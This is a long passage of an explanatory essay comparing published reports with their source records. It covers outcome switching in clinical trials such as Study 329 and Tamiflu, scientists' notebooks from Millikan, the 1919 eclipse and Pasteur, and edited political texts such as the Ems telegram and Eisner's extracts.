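| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017 | 39 of 216 (18%) | not assessed |
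| Pellat and colleagues, 2022 | 23 of 101 (23%) | 6 of the 16 that could be judged |

Part of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a switch. About half of the 39 switches in the cancer drug trials were minor, such as a reworded outcome or one picked from a list of several. Many trials also have no usable record to compare with the article. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado excluded 74 of 290 trials because they were unregistered. Pellat and colleagues found that 49 of their 101 trials had been registered only after they started, so the investigators may have written the registered plan after seeing some results.

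The most reassuring result also comes only from trials with records that could be checked. Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials in which only 6 (5%) of the 123 with a protocol or registry entry had a high risk of bias from switched primary outcomes. The reviewers could find no such record for the other 477 trials, and investigators who leave a good record may well be more careful than those who don't.

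These counts can also miss switches, because an outcome can keep its name while its definition changes. In a 2018 case study that Prieto and colleagues cite, researchers reanalysed one trial with eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 (a large effect) to 0.94 (almost none), and the P value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The investigators could have published any of the eight results under a registry entry that listed the outcome only as "bleeding".

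### COMPare and the journals' objections

Most of these studies came out years after the articles they examined, too late for anyone to correct the articles. In late 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford tried to check articles as they appeared. Their project, COMPare, covered the trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial or, if no such protocol was public, with the registry entry.

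Of the 67 trials Goldacre's team checked, nine reported everything as planned. In total, authors left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying they were new. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that COMPare treated the earliest document as the standard even though investigators may properly amend a protocol later. They considered it an editor's job to judge from the full protocol whether a change was reasonable. Editors also cited limited space and noted that readers can look up the registry entry themselves.

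Investigators can have good reasons to amend a protocol. Chan and colleagues mention practical obstacles that make an outcome impossible to measure, and new evidence that a measure is unreliable. A trial can last for years, and investigators shouldn't have to keep using a blood test that has been discredited since the trial began. Such a change is harmless if they make it before they see how the treatment groups compare. COMPare's totals are also crude, because COMPare counted a minor questionnaire score the same as a death rate, and a trial with dozens of secondary outcomes can contribute a large share of the 354.

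Goldacre's team replied that they were objecting to outcomes that were left out or changed without explanation. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any change made after the trial began. An investigator with a good reason for changing an outcome can give it in a sentence. The investigator can also update an outdated registry entry, and the registry will keep the old version with its date.

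I think the reply succeeds on disclosure, and the editors are right that a discrepancy alone doesn't show that a result is biased. But the evidence is also a reason not to leave the matter to editors' judgment. No article mentioned the switch for any of the 23 switched trials that Pellat and colleagues found, or for any of the 51 in Copenhagen. An editor may have approved some of these changes for excellent reasons, but readers can't tell whether that happened.

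### Why outcomes change

Cohort comparisons are much worse at showing why authors changed their outcomes. In the Copenhagen cohort, the discrepancies favoured significant results in 16 trials and nonsignificant results in 14. They went both ways in 11 trials, and the direction was unclear in the other 10. If authors had always switched outcomes to get a significant result, the discrepancies would have favoured significant results far more often.

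Chan and colleagues offer several explanations for the 14. A drug company may drop a significant result because it favours the rival treatment. In a trial meant to show that two drugs are equally good, or that a new one is no more harmful, a nonsignificant difference is the desired result. Some protocols never named a primary outcome, so there was none to change.

Twenty-three investigators in Copenhagen explained why they had left out efficacy outcomes. Seven cited a lack of statistical significance, seven a lack of space, and seven a lack of clinical importance. The last two reasons may be sincere, but investigators can easily come to see an outcome as clinically unimportant once it has failed to reach significance.

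Journal editors and peer reviewers can also influence what is published. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the missing antidepressant trials went unpublished because companies never submitted them or because journals rejected them. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, asked authors from 893 trials what editors and reviewers had requested, and 258 replied. Only eight said the journal had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, including one who was told to present a single primary outcome although the protocol specified two.

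Requests for extra analyses were far more common. Ninety-four authors received one and 83 complied. About half of the 94 cited avoiding rejection as a motive. In 72 of the 94 cases, the article didn't disclose that the analysis was missing from the protocol. Anyone who later compared these articles with their protocols would find these undeclared additions and might well blame the authors. But 53 authors said the journal had asked them to make their conclusions more cautious, so peer review also removes some exaggeration.

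Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, concluded that selective reporting affects all types of trials, including those with no commercial input. Commercial interest could explain the pattern in the antidepressant trials, but among the cancer drug trials, industry-funded ones were less likely to have switched outcomes than those with non-profit funding (odds ratio 0.22). Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that companies may plan their trials better. They also acknowledge that companies may not publish their failures, which would leave fewer published trials with disappointing results and therefore less reason to switch outcomes.

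Research on how investigators analyse their data has a similar gap. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 22 studies covering 3,140 trials. All 22 had looked for discrepancies between documents, but none had tested whether investigators ran several analyses and chose among them by their results. A researcher would need the rejected analyses to show that, and protocols and registries don't contain them.

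A comparison across many trials can show that significant results are more likely to be published. Showing that a particular author switched an outcome to mislead requires other evidence, such as dated drafts or letters. Such evidence exists for one antidepressant trial.

### Study 329

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) tested paroxetine, sold as Paxil or Seroxat, on adolescents with major depression. It assigned 275 of them to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or placebo. Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

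The protocol had named two primary outcomes, both based on a standard depression scale, and six secondary ones. Paroxetine did not beat placebo significantly on any of the eight. In 2008, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield reported, from company documents released in lawsuits, that the company had tested at least 19 further outcomes and that paroxetine did better than placebo on four. The article's claim of efficacy rested on these four. With 27 tests, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant results, and because measures of the same depression tend to give similar results, one chance finding may be accompanied by others.

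In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, published in the *BMJ*. They followed the original protocol and used the company's study report and patient data. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that neither paroxetine nor imipramine was effective.

The harms changed more. The 2001 article listed five paroxetine patients under "emotional lability", a heading that included suicidal thoughts and gestures. Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour. Some of the increase came from reading individual patients' forms, where a doctor's description of an event was often more alarming than the company's code for it. Nobody could have detected this relabelling from the article or the protocol.

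The reanalysis has limits. The team had to read the patient forms through a cumbersome online system and reviewed only about a third of them. Deciding whether an event counts as suicidal takes judgment, and some members of the team had been expert witnesses in cases against the company. The team's efficacy finding depends much less on such judgments because it is based on outcomes and methods the company had fixed in advance.

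The lawsuits also produced evidence of motive, which comparing protocols with articles could not have revealed. In an internal paper from 1998 on how to handle the disappointing data, company staff advised against telling regulators that the drug had not been shown to work in adolescents, because this would be "commercially unacceptable".

### Tamiflu and the release of study reports

In the 2000s, governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) at great expense, partly because they believed it prevented complications and hospital admissions. In 2006 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, accepted the claim about complications. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers had relied on an article that pooled ten company trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

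The reviewers then asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the trials' clinical study reports. In these documents, often thousands of pages long, a company describes a trial's methods and results for regulators. Roche released the full reports only in 2013, after a public campaign. Jefferson and colleagues based their new Cochrane review, published the following year, on the study reports instead of articles.

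They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It did not significantly reduce hospital admissions, and it caused nausea and vomiting. Patients on the drug had fewer cases of pneumonia, but mostly in trials where nobody had verified the diagnosis. In the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the difference was not significant.

Full access didn't end the dispute. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues analysed individual patients' data from Roche's trials and found fewer hospital admissions, and fewer chest infections needing antibiotics, among patients with confirmed influenza. The Cochrane team had analysed everybody who received the drug, reasoning that doctors usually prescribe it before they know whether a patient has influenza. The two groups were partly answering different questions, but outsiders could now examine the choices they disagreed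 about. In 2006, Cochrane's reviewers had relied on a summary of trials they hadn't seen.

Regulators have since made such checks easier. The European Medicines Agency began to release study reports on request in 2010 and to publish them routinely in 2016, with some redactions. It suspended most of this work in 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023. Health Canada began to publish study reports in 2019. The FDA publishes its own reviews of approved drugs, the source of the data in both Turner studies.

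### What individual patient data can reveal

Even a study report is a summary, and every check so far depends on the underlying data being genuine. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, tested that assumption on 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He had spreadsheets of individual patient data for 153 of the trials and only the manuscripts for the other 373.

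Carlisle (2021) judged that 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) contained false data, compared with six of the trials without them (2%). With the spreadsheets, he could check for many more signs of false data, such as blocks of numbers copied from one set of patients to another, which can't be seen when an author reports only averages.

We can't conclude that he would also have found false data in 44% of the other trials. The 153 trials were more suspect to begin with, because for the first two years he mostly asked for spreadsheets when something looked wrong, and from 2019 the journal required them from certain countries. His verdicts were also one expert's judgment, not the findings of an investigation. But suspicion is unlikely to explain all of a twentyfold difference, and his count of six trials with false data out of 373 is almost certainly too low.

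### Registered reports

Turner's follow-up suggests that registration helped, but a registry can't require journals to publish dull results. Registered reports go further because the journal commits in advance to publishing the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan it reviewed.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

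Selective reporting probably does not explain the whole gap. Some researchers may choose registered reports because they expect a null result and want a guarantee of publication. Also, 41 of the 71 registered reports were replications, which people often undertake because they doubt the original finding. But even among the 30 that tested something new, the share of positive results was only 50%.

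A success rate of 96% is also implausible in itself. Even if every hypothesis in those articles were true, the studies would have needed enough participants to detect nearly every effect, and psychology studies are usually much too small for that. The comparison doesn't show how much of the excess comes from unpublished studies and how much from switched outcomes, hypotheses written after the results or flexible analysis, because registered reports restrict all of these at once.

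By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered the format, according to Turner and colleagues, but few major medical journals did. A company still has to satisfy the FDA with the outcomes it named in advance, but it can then submit a paper to a journal that reports different ones.

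## Scientists' notebooks and recordings compared with their papers

Ethics committees and drug regulators keep files on a trial whether or not its investigators want them to. Most other scientists keep their own records, and outsiders can compare these with the published papers only if somebody saves the notebooks, photographs or tapes and gives them access. This usually happens decades later, and mostly with famous work.

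### Millikan's missing drops

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they fell through air and then rose in an electric field. He calculated each drop's charge from the two speeds, and it was always a whole-number multiple of one small unit. Felix Ehrenhaft, in Vienna, claimed to have found charges smaller than this unit, so a single odd drop could support either side.

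In 1913 Millikan published results for 58 drops. He told readers that "this is not a selected group" but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days.

The historian Gerald Holton read Millikan's notebooks in the 1970s and found that Millikan had judged his runs as he went along, marking some as beauties to publish and noting that something was wrong with others. In a 1981 article, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin counted 107 drops from the period of the published data, 49 of which Millikan had left out. Caltech has put facsimiles of Millikan's *Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks* online, so anyone can repeat the count.

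Franklin found ordinary technical reasons for many of the exclusions. Some drops needed an extra correction for air resistance, and for others Millikan had too few readings or trouble with the apparatus. But Franklin suspected that Millikan excluded one run with a very low charge to avoid giving Ehrenhaft evidence to use against him. Millikan also left out some readings for the drops he published.

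When Franklin recalculated the charge with the excluded drops, it hardly changed, but the statistical error grew. We should expect this when somebody discards outlying results on both sides of the average. Suppose a researcher has 100 measurements that follow a bell curve and keeps only the 50 closest to the middle. The average stays about the same, but the spread falls by about 62%. The standard error calculated from those 50 is about half of what all 100 would give, so the researcher appears to have a more precise result from less data. Millikan's exclusions were less crude but had the same kind of effect.

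Goodstein (2000), in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan*, points out that elsewhere in the paper Millikan described the 58 as the drops on which he had made complete series of observations. On this reading, he was entitled to ignore runs he had broken off. That explains only some of the missing drops, since by Goodstein's own rough count about 75 series were complete. Millikan could have reported that he used 58 of 107 drops and listed the exclusions without losing his result.

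The American Physical Society's *August, 1913* gives Millikan's value for the electron's charge as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, about 0.6% below today's 1.602, and suggests that he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. This is his largest known error, and including every drop would not have corrected it.

### The rejected eclipse plates

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that starlight passing the Sun's edge bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). A calculation based on Newton's gravity gives half as much, 0.87. Two British teams, one at Sobral in Brazil and one on the island of Principe off West Africa, photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919 to see which prediction was right. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, directed the project, and Arthur Eddington led the Principe team.

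The Sobral team used a telescope with a 4-inch lens and a wide-field astrographic telescope. Geoffrey Harvey of the Royal Greenwich Observatory published a new analysis of the surviving plates in 1979.

| Telescope | Bending found in 1919, in arcseconds | Bending found in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral astrographic | 0.93, no error stated | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

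Dyson, Eddington and their colleague Charles Davidson published all three results from the 1919 eclipse but set aside the one from the Sobral astrographic plates. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias. They saw no decisive reason to reject those plates while keeping the ones from Principe, where cloud had spoiled all but two.

The astronomers said they rejected the images for being out of focus, probably because the Sun had heated a mirror. They also couldn't tell whether the heat had changed the telescope's magnification. This matters because bending of light and increased magnification both shift the stars' images away from the Sun, though bending shifts the nearest stars most and magnification shifts the farthest most. The two effects were hard to tell apart because the images were blurred and had been measured in only one direction. In the 1920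 report, the result rises from 0.93 to 1.52 if the magnification is assumed not to have changed. Harvey, who could measure the plates in both directions, got 1.55.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, recalculated the combined result from the published measurements, giving more weight to the more precise telescopes. They got 1.93 without the rejected plates and 1.90 with them, both about six standard errors above the Newtonian prediction.

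The change is small partly because they gave the rejected plates a standard error of 0.9 arcseconds, which has no firm basis. They criticise Earman and Glymour for treating the scatter of individual plates as the uncertainty of the average, but then use a scatter as the uncertainty themselves. When they used Earman and Glymour's figure of 0.48 arcseconds instead, the combined result was 1.82 arcseconds, even closer to Einstein's prediction.

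If the rejected plates had been as precise as the 4-inch ones, including them would have given a combined result of about 1.47, between the two predictions. In a letter of October 1919, Eddington thought the chance errors of both Sobral instruments were small. The case for rejection therefore depends on a systematic error, which shifts all the measurements from a telescope and can't be removed by averaging. The observers had noticed the bad focus while still in Brazil, before anyone measured a plate. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody add that the last few plates gave very different results from the earlier ones, which suggests that the instrument changed during the eclipse.

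The charge of bias also depends on who decided to reject the astrographic result. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, examined the worksheets and letters and concluded that Dyson did. Dyson's staff measured the Sobral plates at Greenwich, the note rejecting the astrographic result appears to be in Dyson's handwriting, and Eddington learned of the 4-inch result by letter. Dyson had been sceptical of relativity and later called the outcome "contrary to my expectations".

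In his first draft, Dyson averaged the two Sobral results and got 1.83, very close to Einstein's figure. Eddington objected, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth", and thought it arbitrary to combine two results that plainly disagreed. Although he has been accused of bias, he was arguing against a more flattering number. Private papers therefore count in the scientists' favour here, unlike in the case of Study 329, where they exposed the motives behind the study.

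Samuel Schindler, a philosopher of science, wrote in 2013 that Kennefick's arguments were ineffective against Earman and Glymour. Showing that Dyson made the decision doesn't show that he had good grounds for it, and Kennefick treats these as separate questions. Kennefick also concedes that Eddington's enthusiasm may have made him keep the Principe plates when another astronomer would have thrown them out. But dropping those plates as well would leave the 4-inch result, which is about six standard errors from the Newtonian value.

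The accusation nevertheless became much better known than the remeasurement. Stephen Hawking wrote in 1988 that a later examination of the photographs had shown errors as great as the effect, although Harvey had found a standard error of 0.11 on an effect of 1.90.

### Pasteur's other vaccine

In May 1881, at a farm in Pouilly-le-Fort near Paris, Louis Pasteur vaccinated 24 sheep against anthrax and left another 24 unvaccinated. He then gave them all a deadly dose of anthrax. Within days the unvaccinated sheep were dead, while nearly all the vaccinated ones stayed well. Pasteur had recently described how to weaken the anthrax microbe by exposing it to oxygen, and he let the public believe he had made the vaccine this way.

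Pasteur's family kept his notebooks private until his grandson gave them to the French national library in 1964. In *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995), the historian Gerald Geison used them to show that the sheep had received a different vaccine, which Pasteur's assistant Charles Chamberland had prepared with potassium dichromate. A rival, Jean-Joseph Toussaint, had already been working on chemical methods, so the difference affected who deserved credit. Pasteur's nephew, who had worked in the laboratory, had told much the same story in 1938, and the notebooks confirmed it.

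Max Perutz, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, attacked the book in the *New York Review of Books*. He defended Pasteur's honesty as well as his science, and thought Geison had made far too much of the discrepancy. Perutz is right that the discrepancy doesn't weaken the trial as evidence that a vaccine could protect sheep from anthrax. But readers also took the trial as proof that the oxygen method worked, and no sheep at Pouilly-le-Fort had received a vaccine made that way. Crediting the oxygen method with the trial's results is relabelling, like crediting the release version of Alder with the preview's results.

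### What Nim's teachers were signing

In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. In their notes, Nim's teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs. Some signs tended to come in a regular order, and Terrace at first thought Nim was making simple sentences.

Terrace changed his mind when he watched the videotapes. The teachers had recorded Nim's signs but not their own, and the tapes showed that the teacher had often made one of Nim's signs just before he did. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace and his colleagues reported that about 40% of Nim's utterances on the tapes they analysed repeated some or all of what the teacher had just signed, and only about 12% were spontaneous. Young children imitate much less and soon begin to make longer sentences, but Nim's utterances stayed at under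 two signs on average. When he signed at greater length, he mostly repeated himself.

Nobody hid anything from Terrace, but the teachers had left half of each conversation out of their notes. Comparing his draft with the notes would have revealed no discrepancy, and only the tapes were complete enough to show him the problem.

Terrace also studied films of other apes, including Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner had trained, and thought he saw the same prompting. The Gardners objected that edited film clips were a poor sample of Washoe's signing. They also blamed Nim's results on his upbringing, since he had about 60 teachers and spent much of his time on drills in a bare classroom. In the Gardners' vocabulary tests, the observers couldn't see the picture that Washoe was naming, so they couldn't prompt her. The tests are good evidence that she knew individual signs, but they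 don't show that she could build sentences.

Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager tested the point about upbringing on Nim himself and reported in 1989 that he signed spontaneously much more often in relaxed conversation than in training sessions. Terrace's 12% therefore applies to Nim in lessons and may be too low for Nim in general. But more spontaneous signing isn't evidence of grammar, and nobody has produced a full record of an ape regularly building new sentences. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh shifted the debate to comprehension. In a 1993 study, her bonobo Kanzi responded correctly to about 72% of some 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl.

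### Coached guards and a failed prophecy

In the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, Philip Zimbardo put young men in a mock prison as guards or prisoners. He stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become cruel. In a 1973 article, Zimbardo and his colleagues wrote that the guards had received only minimal guidance, and concluded that the situation had made ordinary people abusive.

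Thibault Le Texier read the Stanford archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had told the guards what atmosphere they wanted and had given them rules and a daily routine, much of it taken from a mock prison that a student, David Jaffe, had run earlier. Jaffe served as warden in the Stanford experiment, and on one recording he urges a reluctant guard to be tougher for the good of the study.

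Zimbardo and his co-author Craig Haney replied in 2020 that the critics had misrepresented the study and that its lesson about dehumanising environments still held. Zimbardo had also argued that nobody told the guards to commit the worst abuses, and that the guard on the recording never became tough. Both points are fair and make it unlikely that the guards were simply following orders. But the article claimed that cruelty arose from the roles with little prompting, and we can't separate the effect of the roles from that of the coaching. An experimenter who encourages one group to be tough should report this as part of the treatment.

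*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, depends even more on the order of events. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman, had predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. According to the book, her group had grown wary of publicity by December, but when the flood didn't come, the members who had waited together began seeking converts. Festinger and his colleagues explained this by "cognitive dissonance", arguing that people who can't bear to have been wrong try to persuade others that they were right.

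Thomas Kelly examined Festinger's newly opened papers for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025). He argues that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and that its members gave up their beliefs soon after it. He also reports that the researchers and their hired observers, who had secretly joined the group, influenced its actions. Riecken let members treat him as a spiritual authority and later admitted to having "precipitated" the climax.

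If Kelly has the order right, the book loses its main evidence, because missionary work that began before the prophecy failed can't have been a reaction to the failure. The book itself mentions press releases from the preceding months, so the dispute is partly over how much recruiting went on before and after the predicted date. The book's authors are dead and can't reply. Martin went on publishing messages from space beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra, which is hard to square with Kelly's account of a quick collapse. She may have given up the prophecy but kept the religion, while her followers may have given up both. Kelly also had to select from a large archive that other historians have had little time to go through.

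### Is the standard scientific paper a fraud?

In his 1963 radio talk "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?", the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar answered that in one sense it is. He meant that the usual order of introduction, methods, results and discussion misrepresents how scientists think, not that they invent their facts. This order suggests that researchers collect observations with an open mind and then see what follows from them. In practice, they start with a hunch and choose observations to test it, so Medawar wanted the discussion to come first.

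Medawar complained that scientists hide the expectations they had before they saw their results. Kerr's complaint is nearly the opposite: scientists write a hypothesis after seeing the results and pretend they had expected them. Kerr's case is more serious, because readers give extra credit to a successful prediction. Few readers assume that the sections of a paper follow the order in which the work was done, so putting the methods before the results deceives hardly anybody.

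Greenwich measured the bad astrographic plates from Sobral first, beginning on 2 September, and apparently had their low result before the 4-inch one. The eclipse report gives the 4-inch result first, then the astrographic result as a discordant extra. In the real order, Dyson made his final decision to reject the astrographic plates after seeing both results. That somewhat weakens the case for rejecting them, but readers can still recalculate the answer with the plates included, whatever order the astronomers worked in.

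Readers of *When Prophecy Fails* have no such remedy, because the order of events is the evidence. If that order is wrong, nothing else in the book can support the argument. The same is true when researchers claim they chose an outcome, or a rule for excluding data, before they saw the results.

### When an exclusion is justified

General relativity has passed far stricter tests since 1919, but those tests don't show whether Dyson had good reason to reject the plates. If they did, any researcher who threw out awkward data would be justified as long as their theory turned out to be true. The observers' remarks about the focus are much better evidence, because the observers made them before knowing which theory the plates would support. Harvey's remeasurement is better evidence too, because it tested the rejected plates themselves.

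Excluding data can also be harmless for one claim and misleading for another. Millikan's exclusions barely changed his value for the electron's charge but made his measurement look more precise than it was. The natural check is to recalculate with the excluded data, and this has to be done for every claim based on the selected data, including the stated error.

Whether scientists disclosed an exclusion has to be judged separately from whether the exclusion was reasonable. Dyson and his colleagues printed the result they rejected, gave their reasons and supplied the alternative figure of 1.52, so Earman and Glymour could make their accusation in 1980 from the published report alone. Millikan's exclusions may have been about as reasonable as Dyson's, but it was not reasonable to tell readers that he had excluded nothing. Nobody could have made the corresponding accusation against him without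 his notebooks.

### What famous cases leave out

These cases don't show how often scientists' papers depart from their records. Historians studied the records of Millikan, Eddington and Pasteur because these scientists were famous, and they were famous largely because their results were right. A physicist who missed a discovery by throwing out good data is unlikely to have a biographer, let alone an archive. Cases from successful science will therefore tend to make excluding data look more harmless than it is.

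The psychology cases, by contrast, probably make discrepancies between papers and records look more common than they are. Researchers go to an archive when they already doubt a study, and an article that overturns a classic is easier to publish than one that confirms it, so few people would hear about a celebrated experiment whose records matched the paper.

Chan and colleagues avoided both problems in Copenhagen by taking every protocol from a fixed period, whether or not the trial was well known. Doing the same for laboratory science would mean choosing papers at random and asking for the notebooks behind them. Many of those notebooks no longer exist, and the scientists who kept theirs may not be typical.

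## Political and historical documents compared with their originals

Governments keep more of their papers than most scientists do, so the original of a published document often survives. Historians and editors collate the two versions, going through them word by word and recording every difference. They usually take the earliest version as the base and mark each later cut, addition, replacement or move. They complete this list before asking why the text changed and whether the changes matter.

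### The Ems telegram

In July 1870, after French protests, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia withdrew as a candidate for the Spanish throne. The French ambassador, Benedetti, then asked the king at Bad Ems to promise never to support such a candidacy again. The king refused. Heinrich Abeken, one of the king's officials, telegraphed an account to Otto von Bismarck in Berlin and let him decide whether to tell the press. Bismarck released a version less than half as long. *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* contains both texts in English.

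| Abeken's telegram | Bismarck's press release |
|---|---|
| The king refused in person, "the last time somewhat severely" | left out |
| He then sent Benedetti "confirmation of the news" that the prince had withdrawn | left out |
| He added "that he had nothing further to say to the Ambassador" | "His Majesty had nothing further to say to the Ambassador" |

Bismarck's version hardly changes the last line of Abeken's telegram, but the line now means something different. In the telegram, the king has nothing further to say because the matter is settled. In Bismarck's version, he hears the French demand and refuses to see the ambassador again, with no reason given. France declared war six days later. The edit was not the only cause, since the French government had already made a demand that the king was unlikely to accept.

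Bismarck claimed in his memoirs that he had only struck words out, but comparing his version with Abeken's shows that he also added and changed some. He added an opening clause saying that Spain had officially informed France of the withdrawal, which makes the further demand look more unreasonable. Where Abeken wrote that the king had "decided" (*beschlossen*) not to receive Benedetti again, Bismarck wrote that he had "refused" (*abgelehnt*) to. An English reader could miss this change, because the translation reprinted in Beers and Politics' *The outbreak of the Franco-Prussian War* has "decided" in both versions. Even so, the cuts altered the effect of the text more than the additions and changes did.

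### Eisner's extracts and the Munich court

Kurt Eisner, a socialist, became premier of Bavaria in the revolution of November 1918. He believed that Germany was to blame for the First World War and that admitting it would bring a better peace. On 23 November he dictated extracts from Bavarian diplomatic reports to his secretary, Felix Fechenbach, for the newspapers. The most important was a report sent from Berlin on 18 July 1914, five days before Austria-Hungary gave Serbia its ultimatum.

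The archivist Pius Dirr printed Eisner's text beside the originals in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch* (1925). According to bavarikon's *The Controversy Surrounding Eisner's Publications*, Dirr's introduction was biased and he had started a parliamentary inquiry meant to disprove Eisner. But Dirr reports that even Fechenbach's side accepted the documents as accurate when the dispute went to court.

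| Report of 18 July 1914 | Eisner's version |
|---|---|
| Berlin agrees that Austria should use the favourable moment, "even at the risk of further complications" | the same, largely in emphasised type |
| The war can probably be kept local if Austria punishes Serbia without taking territory | left out |
| Germany will not mobilise, and will urge Austria not to mobilise its troops in Galicia, near Russia | left out |
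| Berlin will approach the other powers "in the interest of localising the war" | the report "chats further" about German diplomacy |
| Berlin will claim to be as surprised as everybody else | the same |

Eisner also shortened a telephone message of 31 July. He kept a remark about Britain's honest efforts for peace but dropped the sentence before it, which said that Britain and Germany had made a joint approach to Vienna.

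In 1921 a Munich magazine called the publication a deliberate forgery and reported a claim that Fechenbach was responsible. He sued for libel, and a Munich court heard the case in April and May 1922. His side argued that Eisner had promised only "a few details", that newspapers were short of space, and that official reports didn't always give the full truth.

In the judgment, which Dirr reprints, the court rejected all three arguments. Eisner had introduced the extracts with a call for "the full truth", so readers could expect him to include everything important. The court decided that he had produced "a forgery in the true sense of the word", because the missing passages showed that Germany had recognised the danger of a world war but had not wanted one. It added that he had no right to edit the documents this way even if he believed what he was trying to prove. Fechenbach's own lawyer conceded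 that the text was objectively a forgery. The court acquitted all but one of the defendants.

The court was right that the cuts changed the meaning, but it read the report too favourably to Germany. In the full report, Berlin still gives Austria a free hand "even at the risk of a war with Russia", and the cuts removed some passages that would have helped Eisner. In one, German officials discuss how Serbia's neighbours might gain territory from the war. The uncut report therefore describes a government that wanted a local war and accepted the risk of a much larger one. The judges were not detached either; they wrote that every German felt the effects of the Versailles peace daily and had a right to work for its revision.

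Eisner also attributed the report to Count Lerchenfeld, the respected Bavarian envoy in Berlin, although Lerchenfeld's deputy, Hans von Schoen, had written it. The court accepted that this might have been an oversight, and Eisner correctly named Schoen as the author in a speech five days later. According to Dirr, Schoen complained in a newspaper in August 1919 that the cuts had distorted his report.

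### *The Will to Power*

Friedrich Nietzsche collapsed in January 1889 and never wrote again. He left notebooks with material for a major work that he had thought of calling *The Will to Power*. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, and his friend Heinrich Köselitz oversaw a book made from these notes, which appeared under that title in 1901. The 1906 edition expanded it to 1,067 sections. They arranged the book by subject, following a brief plan Nietzsche had written in March 1887.

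Nearly all the sentences in *The Will to Power* are Nietzsche's, but its editors often changed their order. In June 1887 he wrote a continuous essay on European nihilism in 16 numbered paragraphs. The 1906 edition divides it among sections 4, 5, 55 and 114, and readers have to read 114 before 55 to follow the argument. Early in the essay Nietzsche calls morality the great antidote to nihilism, and soon afterwards he says that Europeans no longer need this antidote so badly, but the book puts more than a hundred sections between the two remarks.

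The editors also chose the ending. The book closes with the declaration that the world is "the will to power—and nothing besides", which reads like the conclusion of a long argument. Nietzsche wrote that note in the summer of 1885, nearly two years before the plan the editors followed.

Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari went back to the manuscripts and, from 1967, published a complete edition with the notebooks in chronological order. It reassembled the nihilism essay and restored Nietzsche's many competing plans, which show that he dropped the title in late summer 1888 and used some of the material in other books. Montinari reported that Nietzsche had numbered 374 notes for the project. The earlier editors left out 104 of them and printed 137 of the rest incompletely or with changes. They also printed some of Nietzsche's excerpts from other authors, including Tolstoy, as his own thoughts.

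The editors had some basis for what they did. Nietzsche had announced a work with this title in 1887, and notes arranged by subject are easier to read than the notebooks. But the editors could have called the book a selection and dated every note. Walter Kaufmann's 1967 English edition kept their arrangement but supplied the dates, so a reader can see that the conclusion was written first. Putting the notes in chronological order also takes some judgment, because Nietzsche reused notebooks and filled some from back to front.

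### The Gulf of Tonkin intercepts

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

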